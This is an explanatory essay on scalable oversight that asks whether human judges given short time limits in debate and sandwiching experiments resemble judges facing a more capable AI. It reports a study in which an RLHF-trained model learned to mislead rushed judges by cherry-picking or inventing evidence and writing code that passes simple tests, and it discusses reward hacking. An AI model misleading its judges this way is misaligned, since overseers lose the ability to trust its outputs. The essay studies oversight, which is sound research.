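# Time limits and capability gaps: does a rushed human judge resemble one facing a more capable AI?

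## Why do oversight experiments limit the time human judges have?

Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging an AI system's work reliably even when the system is more capable than the people judging it. The overseer is whoever has to decide whether the system's output is good. In experiments, researchers call the person or model in this role the judge. Much of the evidence about these methods comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately handicapped the judge, often with a time limit, such as a few minutes for a question that deserves half an hour. How closely a judge who has run out of time resembles one who lacks the ability to evaluate the work is an open question, and the value of many experiments depends on the answer.

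AI systems need oversight because of the way developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Some newer methods use machines for more of the rating, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement". They worry about the human raters because outputs grow longer and more complex with every generation of models, raters work under time pressure, and training builds their mistakes into the next system.

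*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model affected the mistakes of human judges working under time limits. The researchers used RLHF to train a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, then gave paid readers three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but with one of the two reward models tested, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Among students who had ten minutes to check each computer program, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Although the researchers had not set out to teach it to mislead people, the trained model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

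A method that promises to prevent such failures is hard to test. The judge has to be weaker than the system, so that there is a gap to overcome, but someone has to know the right answers to mark the judge's verdicts. If the system were more capable than everyone, no one could write the answer key, and a method that failed might look just like one that worked. When Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they also had no system to practise on that broadly exceeded human abilities.

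It has become easier to pair human judges with an AI that knows more than they do. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people without expertise in ten scientific and technological developments and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue in front of them. But the answer key still came from what people already knew. Otherwise, researchers have mostly weakened the judge and withheld the answers, using this artificial handicap to stand in for the gap between people and a more capable system.

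### Debate and the first stand-ins

The main candidates to stand in for a capability gap date back to the paper that proposed debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. The judge can be less capable than the debaters. For example, a beginner at Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman program, is good, but can watch a second copy of the program reply, follow the game to its end and count the score.

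In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most things, so the three researchers proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who reasoned better. The debaters would see something that the judge could not. In a small test with pictures of handwritten digits, the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand.

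For experiments with people, they suggested debates between humans in fields where the experts have much more time than the judge, a large amount of outside information, or expertise that the judge lacks. These three stand-ins appear in a single sentence, at the end of a list of worries about whether judges could follow arguments built on unfamiliar concepts. They did not rank the stand-ins there or address whether a result obtained with one would carry over to the others.

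Experimenters have since tried all three. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) limited the judge's information. The debaters had read a short story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the brief quotations they revealed. Even this design had to discourage long debates, because debaters with unlimited rounds might reveal the whole story, so the team took a small penalty off the judge's score for each extra round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the story in the same way in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and acknowledged that future models may surpass the people overseeing them in other ways besides having seen more. Carro and colleagues, who used non-experts, come closest to using expertise as the stand-in.

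To test whether the second debater helps, an experiment needs a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as that condition. A single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater also faces one source that may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

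### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a more general design, which Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail and tried. It starts with a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

The non-experts understand what the task is for but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. They must still get reliable work out of the model and have good grounds for believing they succeeded. The model has most of the ability the task needs but can't be relied on to use it as asked. The experts take part only at the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

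In one of Cotra's examples, researchers train a model to write short programs using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then look for a way for people who cannot code to train a model to the same standard. In another, they train a model to translate between English and French with help from people fluent in both, then give the training job to people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary. In both examples, people who have the ability the participants lack can score the results.

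Bowman and colleagues require that the non-experts get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In a medical version, people with no clinical training would have to get sound advice from a language model without opening a medical book. If they went wrong, the experts would catch the error, and the researchers could revise the method and run the whole cycle again. They hope to end up with a method that works on the first attempt, because if a system surpassed every expert, nobody could catch such errors.

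For their own trial, they relaxed the design by dropping the experts and using existing tests that came with an answer key. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on these tests than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided. One test consisted of exam questions from specialist subjects, where the participants lacked knowledge, much like Cotra's non-coders. The other test gave them too little time.

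### A story and a clock

A story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A judge with only five minutes can skim, search for a keyword or use whatever help the experiment provides, but cannot read the whole story, which makes a multiple-choice question about the plot hard. Other readers have already answered the same question without a time limit, and the researchers treat their majority answer as correct. The two groups may be equally good readers, with only the time limit making the judges non-experts and the others experts.

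The questions come from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long texts. This required questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. Hired writers read each text and wrote the questions. Five workers then attempted each question with 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose an answer, while three or five others read the whole text and answered at their own pace. The questions that most of the hurried workers got wrong, 3,360 out of 6,737, became the hard half of the dataset. The time limit was meant to filter out easy questions, but it also gave oversight researchers a measured gap between rushed and unrushed readers.

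Later teams had good reasons to reuse these questions. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying round supplied the correct answers, and those answers are dependable. When three new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the official answer 93.5% of the time. Pang and colleagues considered the cost of $9.10 per question expensive, but the work didn't require specialists such as physicists or surgeons, and later teams could avoid the expense by reusing the questions. Many of the texts are also little-known science fiction stories, so judges can rarely answer the questions from memory.

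Researchers can also choose the size of the handicap. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the story, along with a written argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that added counter-arguments, timed a group of judges in a pilot and then allowed five minutes per judgement. That was enough time to read the arguments and excerpts but far too little to read the whole story.

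| Study | Time per question or judgement | Help beyond the text itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds, plus 30 to finalise the answer | Excerpts and an argument for each answer, in the fullest condition |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes | The same, then counter-arguments |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | A chat assistant, in the assisted condition |
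| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | One model's answer and its argument |

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues explicitly chose to limit judges' time rather than rely on a gap in expertise. They thought arguments for opposing answers might be most useful for dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, and for long text where a reader could find the answer but would need a lot of time. They chose long text, and admitted that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

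### From the rushed judge to the outclassed one

Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment as being in a position "analogous to the situation we expect to find ourselves in" with more capable models. These non-experts have a capable assistant that they cannot trust, and no straightforward way to be certain that any particular decision is correct. The same is true of a reader with five minutes and of someone who has never studied the subject, but the same help may not work for both. A debater can help the rushed reader by pointing to the decisive paragraph, but someone who lacks the concepts used in that paragraph may still not understand it.

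Bowman and colleagues declined to conclude that their chat method would be good enough for overseeing more capable future systems. A similar doubt arises when the judge is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model under the supervision of a weaker one. They cautioned that the two share similar architectures and training data, whereas a gap between humans and a superhuman system "may involve qualitatively different failure modes". They partly answered this concern by noting that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would closely resemble their experiment. That answer is less helpful for experiments with human judges. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the advantage of AI systems probably lies less in computation than in the ability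 to learn facts about the universe that humans have not learned. A judge who only needs more time to read is a poor match for that gap.

So anyone who takes success in the timed reading task as good news about overseeing much stronger systems is assuming that a method that helps a rushed judge will also help one who is much less capable than the AI. The task itself cannot test that assumption.

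## When is a gap one of amount, and when is it one of kind?

One way to tell a rushed judge from an outclassed one is to give both more time and see who improves. Suppose a judge answers many questions of the same sort without help, and let a(t) be the share of right answers with time t for each question. The graph of a(t) is the judge's accuracy curve, and the level at which it flattens is the judge's ceiling. For a target accuracy q, such as 90%, T(q) is the least time per question the judge needs to reach q. If the ceiling is below q, T(q) does not exist.

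A judge has a time gap if T(q) is finite with the knowledge and skill the judge already has. Some judges level off below q but could learn something that would raise their curve, so their gap closes only after study. A gap is one of kind if no feasible amount of time, including time spent on study, would get the judge to q. A generous limit on feasible time is a working life of about 80,000 hours. The judge may use textbooks and practice but gets no help from the AI system whose work is being judged.

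### Three judges with the same score

In an invented example, Ida, Joel and Petra answer four-option questions about long engineering reports. With five minutes per question, all three score 50%. Ida is an engineer, and with half an hour per question she scores 90%. Joel knows no engineering, and he still scores 50% with half an hour or even a whole day per question. After a 300-hour engineering course, he scores 85%. Petra takes the same course and keeps studying long after it ends, but never improves.

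| Judge | 5 minutes per question | 30 minutes per question | 30 minutes, after 300 hours of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 50% | 90% | Not needed |
| Joel | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Petra | 50% | 50% | 50% |

We can't tell much from the shared score about how each of them got it. A judge who can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will average 50%. A judge who finds the answer to a third of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest will also average 50%, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. Ida may have happened to find the right page for a third of the questions, while Joel and Petra may have ruled out answers that sounded silly.

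A second test at 30 minutes would separate Ida from the others, but telling Joel from Petra takes 300 hours of teaching. A researcher who stopped after 200 hours would have put them in the same group. Petra might also improve after another thousand hours, or with a better teacher. A flat curve therefore can't prove by itself that a gap is one of kind. We would also need a reason to think the curve will stay flat.

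The answer also depends on how accurate the job requires Joel to be. He can reach 80% by studying, but nothing in the example shows that he will ever reach 90%.

### What a single time limit hides

Psychologists have long measured how accuracy changes with time. According to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, the psychologist Wickelgren argued that plotting the whole curve was far better than running separate experiments at single speeds. He expected a typical curve to stay at chance for an initial period, then rise steeply and level off.

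*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes an experiment in which Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity, roughly how much they can keep in mind at once. Participants had to identify the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On these mismatched strings, both groups were guessing when they answered fastest and appeared equally accurate when they had enough time, but the high-capacity group's accuracy rose faster in between. Someone who tested only at a middling deadline might have concluded that one group was simply better at the task.

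These were split-second decisions about letters, so they can't show whether a hard technical question creates a gap of amount or one of kind. But the remedy for slower tasks is the same: test judges at several deadlines. Heitz says that as few as three deadlines are enough to describe a curve mathematically, and that experimenters often use five to eight. The timed reading studies of oversight have mostly given their judges only one deadline.

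Researchers often fit such data with a formula in which accuracy approaches a limit exponentially. If guessing alone gives accuracy g, the ceiling is A, the rate of improvement is r and the initial delay is d, then after the delay

a(t) = A − (A − g) × e^(−r(t − d))

and solving for the time needed to reach a target between g and A gives

T(q) = d + (1/r) × ln[(A − g) / (A − q)].

Ida's two scores fit a curve with no delay, a ceiling of 95% and a rate of 0.088 per minute. On that curve she needs 30 minutes to reach 90%, 48 minutes to reach 94% and 74 minutes to reach 94.9%, and she never reaches 95%. So even a judge with an ordinary time gap can't reach some levels of accuracy, however much time she has.

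De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, note that the rate can be read as a person's speed and the ceiling as their power, the highest accuracy they can reach. They also warn against confusing the time people have with the time they choose to take. More available time generally raises accuracy. But once researchers control for people's ability and the difficulty of the questions, longer responses are more accurate only up to a point, and less accurate beyond it. That point comes earlier on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning. The time each judge chose to spend is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy curve, so experimenters have to set the time limits themselves.

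People who design exams draw a related distinction. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* defines a power test as one that gives people enough time for every question and scores them on correctness. A speed test has easy questions, but too many for most people to finish, and the score is the number completed. A speeded test combines the two, because most people run out of time but are still scored on correctness. A judge who has five minutes for a 5,000-word story is much like someone taking a speeded test.

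The psychologist Thurstone defined ability as the level of difficulty at which a person has an even chance of succeeding, given "infinite time". *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, which quotes this definition, says performance on power tests should level off, so testers don't need to wait forever. By Thurstone's definition, giving Ida five minutes instead of thirty lowers her score but doesn't change her ability, whereas studying does change Joel's.

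### Three meanings of "no amount of time would do"

When people say that no amount of time would let a judge evaluate an answer, they sometimes mean that evaluating it is impossible in principle. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip. If nobody ever reveals the coin, the judge learns nothing from a debate about whether it landed heads, however long the debate lasts. Computation is rarely impossible in this sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a note to *Superintelligence* (2014) that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation a computer can. He adds that we can conclude little from this about what people can achieve in practice.

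In other cases the judge could succeed, but only after learning something. A person who reads no Hungarian won't understand a Hungarian contract however long they look at it, but could after a few years of lessons. Joel would also have to learn first. His T(85%) is 300 hours if it includes the time he spends on the course and infinite if it doesn't, which is why the definition of a time gap specifies present knowledge.

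The time required can also be finite but more than is available. If a company receives 1,000 engineering reports a day with one question about each, Ida would need 500 hours a day to answer them at 90% accuracy. The checking budget, meaning the human time available for one output, may then be closer to five minutes than thirty. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) observes that human time is typically among the most expensive resources in oversight. The company could solve its problem by hiring 62 more engineers like Ida, but hiring 62 more people like Petra wouldn't help.

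People can easily confuse what is feasible for a judge with what the judge has time to do, and then every long task looks like a gap in kind. Extreme cases do blur the boundary. Anyone who knows what a prime number is could start counting the primes below a 90-digit number, but nobody could finish by hand in a working life. By the definition above, that is a gap in kind, even though the person understands every step. Anyone who measures T(q) therefore also has to describe what the judge lacks.

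### What the judge lacks

A house buyer who hasn't seen the surveyor's report has an information gap. The buyer may not know that the roof is about to collapse, but will understand this as soon as the seller hands over the report. Experiments that hide a story from the judge also create an information gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. That makes the experiment easy to interpret, but it leaves out any advantage the AI has in reasoning or persuasion.

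A judge has a knowledge gap when they haven't learned facts or methods that some people know. A cook who has never heard that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous can inspect a bean stew for an hour without seeing the danger, but someone who knows could explain it in one sentence. Joel's gap is mostly of this kind, although he has to learn methods as well as facts.

Two people with the same information and knowledge can still differ in skill. Both may know the rules of sudoku and look at the same half-finished grid, but only one notices that it has no solution. Researchers can imitate this skill gap by using a weaker language model as the judge, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that such a model may reason so poorly about the arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise.

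A concept gap exists when the judge lacks the ideas needed to understand the answer or the reasons for it. Suppose a parent praises a child's best exam results, notices that worse ones usually follow, and concludes that praise makes the child lazy. The true explanation may be regression to the mean. An unusually good result is usually due partly to luck, and the child is unlikely to be as lucky on the next exam. A parent who lacks this idea could look through ten more years of results and become more confident in the wrong explanation.

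There is no sharp line between these gaps. An information gap becomes a time gap if the seller hands over a 400-page report an hour before the sale. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the question includes a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky. The judge is free to look at all of it but could never take it in, so Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters reveal small parts, as they would if the picture were secret.

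Extra time can make up for a gap in skill when the work divides into small steps. The weaker sudoku player can try every possibility in turn and will eventually find the contradiction. Extra time may help much less if the player has to keep many connected facts in mind at once, because human working memory holds only about four or five items.

The boundary between knowledge and concepts is even less clear, since people also learn concepts from teachers and textbooks. For oversight, the important difference is whether anyone can teach the judge what they lack. A knowledge gap is by definition a lack of something that other people know, but a concept gap may involve an idea that no person has yet had.

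### Faster minds and better ones

Bostrom draws a similar distinction among AI systems. In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, he defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would need only seconds to get through a book and half a day to produce a doctoral thesis. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. (He describes a third form, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together.)

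A person overseeing a speed superintelligence would mainly face time gaps, because a human could follow any of its lines of thought given long enough. But four hours of thinking at ten thousand times human speed would take a human 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years. At a million times human speed, Bostrom calculates, the system could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A difference in speed alone can therefore leave a gap too large for a person to close in a lifetime.

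Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, but none of these animals has complex structured language or can make elaborate long-term plans. He attributes the difference to particular features of the human brain. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had already asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight.

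Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes although their minds otherwise work normally. He takes this as evidence that some human talents depend on specialised brain circuits, and that there may be other talents which no human has. For oversight, amusia is perhaps the more useful comparison, because people with amusia can learn from others that they are missing something. Listening all day would presumably do little to help them judge whether two melodies match.

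These comparisons make quality superintelligence easier to imagine, but they are weak evidence about which tasks would defeat a human overseer. Bostrom calls intelligence quality a murky concept and says we have no experience of minds above the human range. He expects that the problems only such a mind could solve would have many interdependent parts and no steps that someone could verify separately. Some might require representations too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. He doesn't claim to have a list of these problems, and he notes elsewhere in the book that the line between speed and quality is blurred for AI systems that don't imitate the brain.

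Speed is also much easier to experiment with, because an experimenter can halve a judge's time but has no comparable way to remove half of the judge's concepts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests drawing a separate curve for each task and each way of increasing intelligence. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching together might be only a little faster than one. But it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's intelligence by ten.

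### Finding an answer and checking one

Finding an answer and checking one are different tasks, and a judge has a separate accuracy curve for each. Nobody with only a pencil and paper could find two 100-digit numbers that multiply to a given 200-digit number. But anyone who remembers long multiplication can check two factors they are given. The check takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications plus the additions, which is several days of work. The same person can therefore have a gap in kind for finding the factors and a time gap for checking them.

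Irving and colleagues use the mathematics of computation to describe this difference. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the algorithm can solve only the problems in a class called P. If a more powerful system proposes solutions for it to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If two systems debate over many rounds, it can judge problems in PSPACE, a still broader class of problems that need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time to solve.

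One example is counting the primes below a very large number. One debater, Alice, states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. They continue until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a 90-digit range this takes about 300 rounds, and until the final test the judge only has to add and subtract. *Debate is efficient with your time* goes further and shows that, for problems like these, the amount the judge has to read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length, which means that doubling the length adds only a fixed amount of reading.

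These results are encouraging for a judge who is short of time. But the judge in this theory has no other weakness, since the algorithm already contains the rules for adding numbers and recognising primes. Irving and colleagues say that the complexity arguments are only analogies. The arguments don't cover a judge who has never learned what a prime number is.

A judge can sometimes check the result of a task without understanding how it was done, as a beginner at Go can by counting the final score. This works only if the result is as easy to read as a Go score.

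Checking can also be harder than producing. A home baker can easily make a cake without nuts but can't tell by looking whether a cake from a shop contains them, so the baker has an information gap only when checking. In other cases, the judge can check only part of what matters. Someone who reads English but not Hungarian can tell within minutes whether an English translation is clear and well written, but will never learn from the English alone whether it is faithful to the original. An overseer can be in this position even when the translation system isn't superhuman.

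## What does a rushed judge have that an outclassed judge lacks?

A rushed judge still has most of what judging requires. Suppose Nadia and Oscar must each decide whether a sixty-page clinical trial report gives good evidence that a new drug prevents headaches. Nadia is a statistician with only five minutes to decide. Oscar has a free week but has never studied statistics.

The researchers measured twenty aspects of health, such as sleep, blood pressure and headaches, and only headaches showed a statistically significant improvement. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the significance test for each aspect, and the twenty results are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of appearing to help with at least one. The headache result is therefore weak evidence, unless the researchers singled out headaches in advance.

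Nadia understands that she is being asked whether the improvement is more than luck would easily produce. She knows that the relevant evidence is how many things the researchers measured and which of them they chose beforehand, and she knows to look for it in the methods section. When her five minutes are up, she knows roughly what she hasn't read, so if she never reached the methods section, she can say that she isn't sure.

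Oscar may lack all four of these. He thinks the question is whether people on the drug had fewer headaches, and they did. He spends most of the week on the headache graphs, which are accurate. He reads the list of twenty measurements, but takes it as a sign that the researchers were thorough. By Friday he has read every page and can't think of anything else to check.

A judge who lacks concepts sometimes knows it, as someone who can't read Hungarian knows they haven't understood a Hungarian contract. But Oscar recognises nearly every word in the report and finds nothing to make him doubt his reading.

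Knowing what you have missed is valuable even when it doesn't raise your score. Ida the engineer and Joel the non-engineer both scored 50% with five minutes per question. Suppose that out of 120 questions, Ida finds the answers to 40 and guesses another 20 correctly, while Joel gets his 60 by ruling out silly answers and guessing. If both can pass any question they are unsure of to a colleague, Ida answers 40 questions, all correctly, and passes the other 80 to the colleague. Joel can't tell his good answers from his bad ones, so he has to pass on all 120 or let about 60 mistakes through. An experiment that makes judges answer every question would hide this difference.

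### What beginners see in a physics problem

Oscar is invented, but there is evidence that people who lack the relevant concepts see different things in the same few lines of text than people who have them. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked everyone to group the problems by similarity of solution, without solving them.

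The undergraduates sorted mostly by the objects in the problems, with groups such as "blocks on inclined planes" and "rotational things". The PhD students sorted by the physical law they would use, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Problems that the PhD students put together often had no objects or keywords in common, and even the equations looked different. Of the 20 labels that more than one person on either side used, the two sides shared only five.

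The undergraduates weren't short of time. They took 12 minutes on average, while the PhD students took 18. Both the undergraduates and the PhD students sorted the cards into between eight and nine groups, and their groups barely changed when they sorted the cards again. An undergraduate who wondered whether they had understood the task would have seen no warning sign in their time or consistency.

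In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues used new problems whose appearance often didn't match the law needed to solve them. Two of the problems mentioned energy, but solving both required conservation of momentum. A student who had taken one mechanics course grouped them as "Conservation of Energy". He knew the name of the law but took any mention of energy as a sign that it applied. If he were judging someone else's solution, he might accept a wrong one just because it used the vocabulary he expected.

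The undergraduates knew which words to look at. When eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them decide how difficult a problem was, the graduate students circled fewer, and almost all of theirs were words that the novices had circled too. The difference was in what people inferred from the words. Chi and colleagues asked two physicists and two students with A grades in mechanics which features of a problem had suggested their approach. The physicists mentioned things that the text didn't state, such as that no external forces were acting, which the students almost never did. A debater who pointed these students to the decisive sentence would have helped them little, because they had probably noticed it already.

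The physicists also needed to read surprisingly little before suggesting a possible law. One of them made her first suggestion after reading, on average, a fifth of each problem. If she had run out of time at that point, she would still have had a good idea of what to look for in the rest.

The groups were small, and some of these comparisons rest on one or two people. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, reports that the study inspired many others, but not all of their results match it. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave some of the original problems to students in three introductory classes and reported contrasting findings. The division between beginners and experts may be less clean than the results from the eight undergraduates suggested. No one in the original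 study judged another person's answer, and the undergraduates could have learned what they lacked from a physics course. The study shows that a judge can read everything, look at the right words and still miss the point, but it can't show how often this would happen to someone overseeing an AI system.

### Checking a step without knowing the words

Irving and colleagues raised this problem when they proposed debate. They expected sophisticated arguments to depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand, and perhaps on ways of reasoning that no human yet understands. They compared this to a judge who doesn't know how probabilities work, and who may therefore be unable to combine several pieces of evidence correctly even if the debaters describe each piece honestly. Oscar is already in this position. A more capable system might use methods as foreign to statisticians as statistics is to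 him. A debater relying on such a method would have to convince the judge that it was sound, which Irving and colleagues admitted might be impossible.

But they also suggest that a judge may not need to understand everything. They imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing their disagreement until it comes down to a single step, which might look like this:

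1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

The terms come from category theory, a branch of mathematics, but a judge who has never heard of it can replace them with familiar words. The argument is then that the heir is the eldest child of a mayor, there is only one mayor, and a mayor has only one eldest child, so there is only one heir. If Alice and Bob both accept the first three lines and Alice denies the fourth, Alice is wrong. She can't then claim that the second line was false, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

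The judge still doesn't know whether the first three lines are true, and accepts them only because Alice and Bob do. A mathematician would object to two of them. Forgetful functors exist between many kinds of structure, so the second line has to mean the one that turns groups into sets. A functor can also have several left adjoints, although they are all equivalent. Neither objection invalidates this argument, but if neither debater had a reason to mention them, the judge would never find out.

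Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain unfamiliar words. The evidence isn't very encouraging. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, report that in earlier experiments with abstract content, people accepted the invalid argument "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" about 60–70% of the time, and the invalid argument "if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q" about 40–60% of the time. In the language of category theory, an argument of the first form might say that every free functor is a left adjoint, that this functor is a left adjoint, and that it must therefore be free.

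People reject these arguments more often when they can easily think of a counterexample. Many would accept that all flowers need water, that roses need water, and that roses are therefore flowers. The mistake is obvious when the same argument is made about humans instead of roses. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can hardly think of one that breaks the rule. But in a debate, the honest side could point out that the argument has the same form as the one about humans and flowers. The people in those experiments had no debater to point this out, so the figures probably underestimate how well a judge would do in a good debate.

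A judge who can check every step could also fail because the debate is too long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this is enough, as it is for the beginner judging a game of Go, but they suspect that real people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

Replacing the words works in the example because the step is valid whatever the words mean. That is also why a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But people routinely reason with concepts that nobody has formalised. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a nursing home's new rules respect its residents' dignity. They can narrow the dispute to one rule, which locks the bedroom doors at night, and one resident, who wanders. The judge must still decide whether locking that resident's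 door would be undignified. Nobody can settle this from the form of a sentence, so the judge has to know what dignity is. If an AI system's argument depended on an equally informal concept that the judge had never learned, the judge would have neither a rule to apply nor an understanding of the word.

Combining evidence causes similar trouble, because a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could sum up all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations add up, like the costs in a budget, but it is less clear whether it would work for a diagnosis in which one symptom changes the meaning of another. They hope that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions, but warn that this may fail when AI systems need powerful informal reasoning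 or when people cannot formalise what they want.

### The question nobody asks

In a debate about a proof, someone has at least raised the right question. When Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a commenter warned that people may not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions, let alone evaluate a design. The commenter's example was *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a post by johnswentworth.

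In the scenario, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The design works as intended, and they share the plans online. They never think to ask whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes if asked, but it had no reason to raise the subject. By the time people realize the danger, the plans have spread widely.

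A rushed judge could list several questions they would have asked with more time. The person in this scenario had as much time as they liked and believed they had finished. Unlike Oscar, though, this person knows what a bomb is and only needed someone to mention it.

A debater might do that. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport but sees at once why it matters. Similarly, an opponent rewarded for finding flaws in the generator would have good reason to mention the bomb. Oscar would be harder to help this way. If a debater asked him how many things the researchers had measured, he could correctly answer "twenty"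 and still understand no more than before.

johnswentworth concludes that safety shouldn't depend on every user asking the right question every time, because eventually somebody won't. He would rather have designers deal with the danger once, as they do with a table saw that stops on contact with skin. One reader replied that people have probably become better at anticipating accidents over the last few centuries and could keep improving. Another suggested that the AI should keep talking to users until it was clear that they understood the consequences. That would work well in the fusion case, where the consequences are easy to explain.

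### What haste adds

So far Nadia looks better placed than Oscar, but he has some advantages. He can read a difficult paragraph five times and spend an hour on each line of the argument about functors. Hurrying may also change how people reason.

Time pressure may increase belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Irving and colleagues worry about this bias because a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They cite two studies that found time pressure affects the bias and one that didn't. When people had to judge syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) within ten seconds, they relied more on their beliefs and gave fewer logically correct answers.

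*Reasoning under time pressure. A study of causal conditional inference* (2009), the study that found no effect, used "if ... then" statements about causes. People drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, whether or not the conclusions followed, and even when the researchers told them to assume the statements were true. Time pressure considerably reduced the number of conclusions they drew overall but didn't change the strength of this bias. So a judge with plenty of time also has the bias when assessing this sort of argument.

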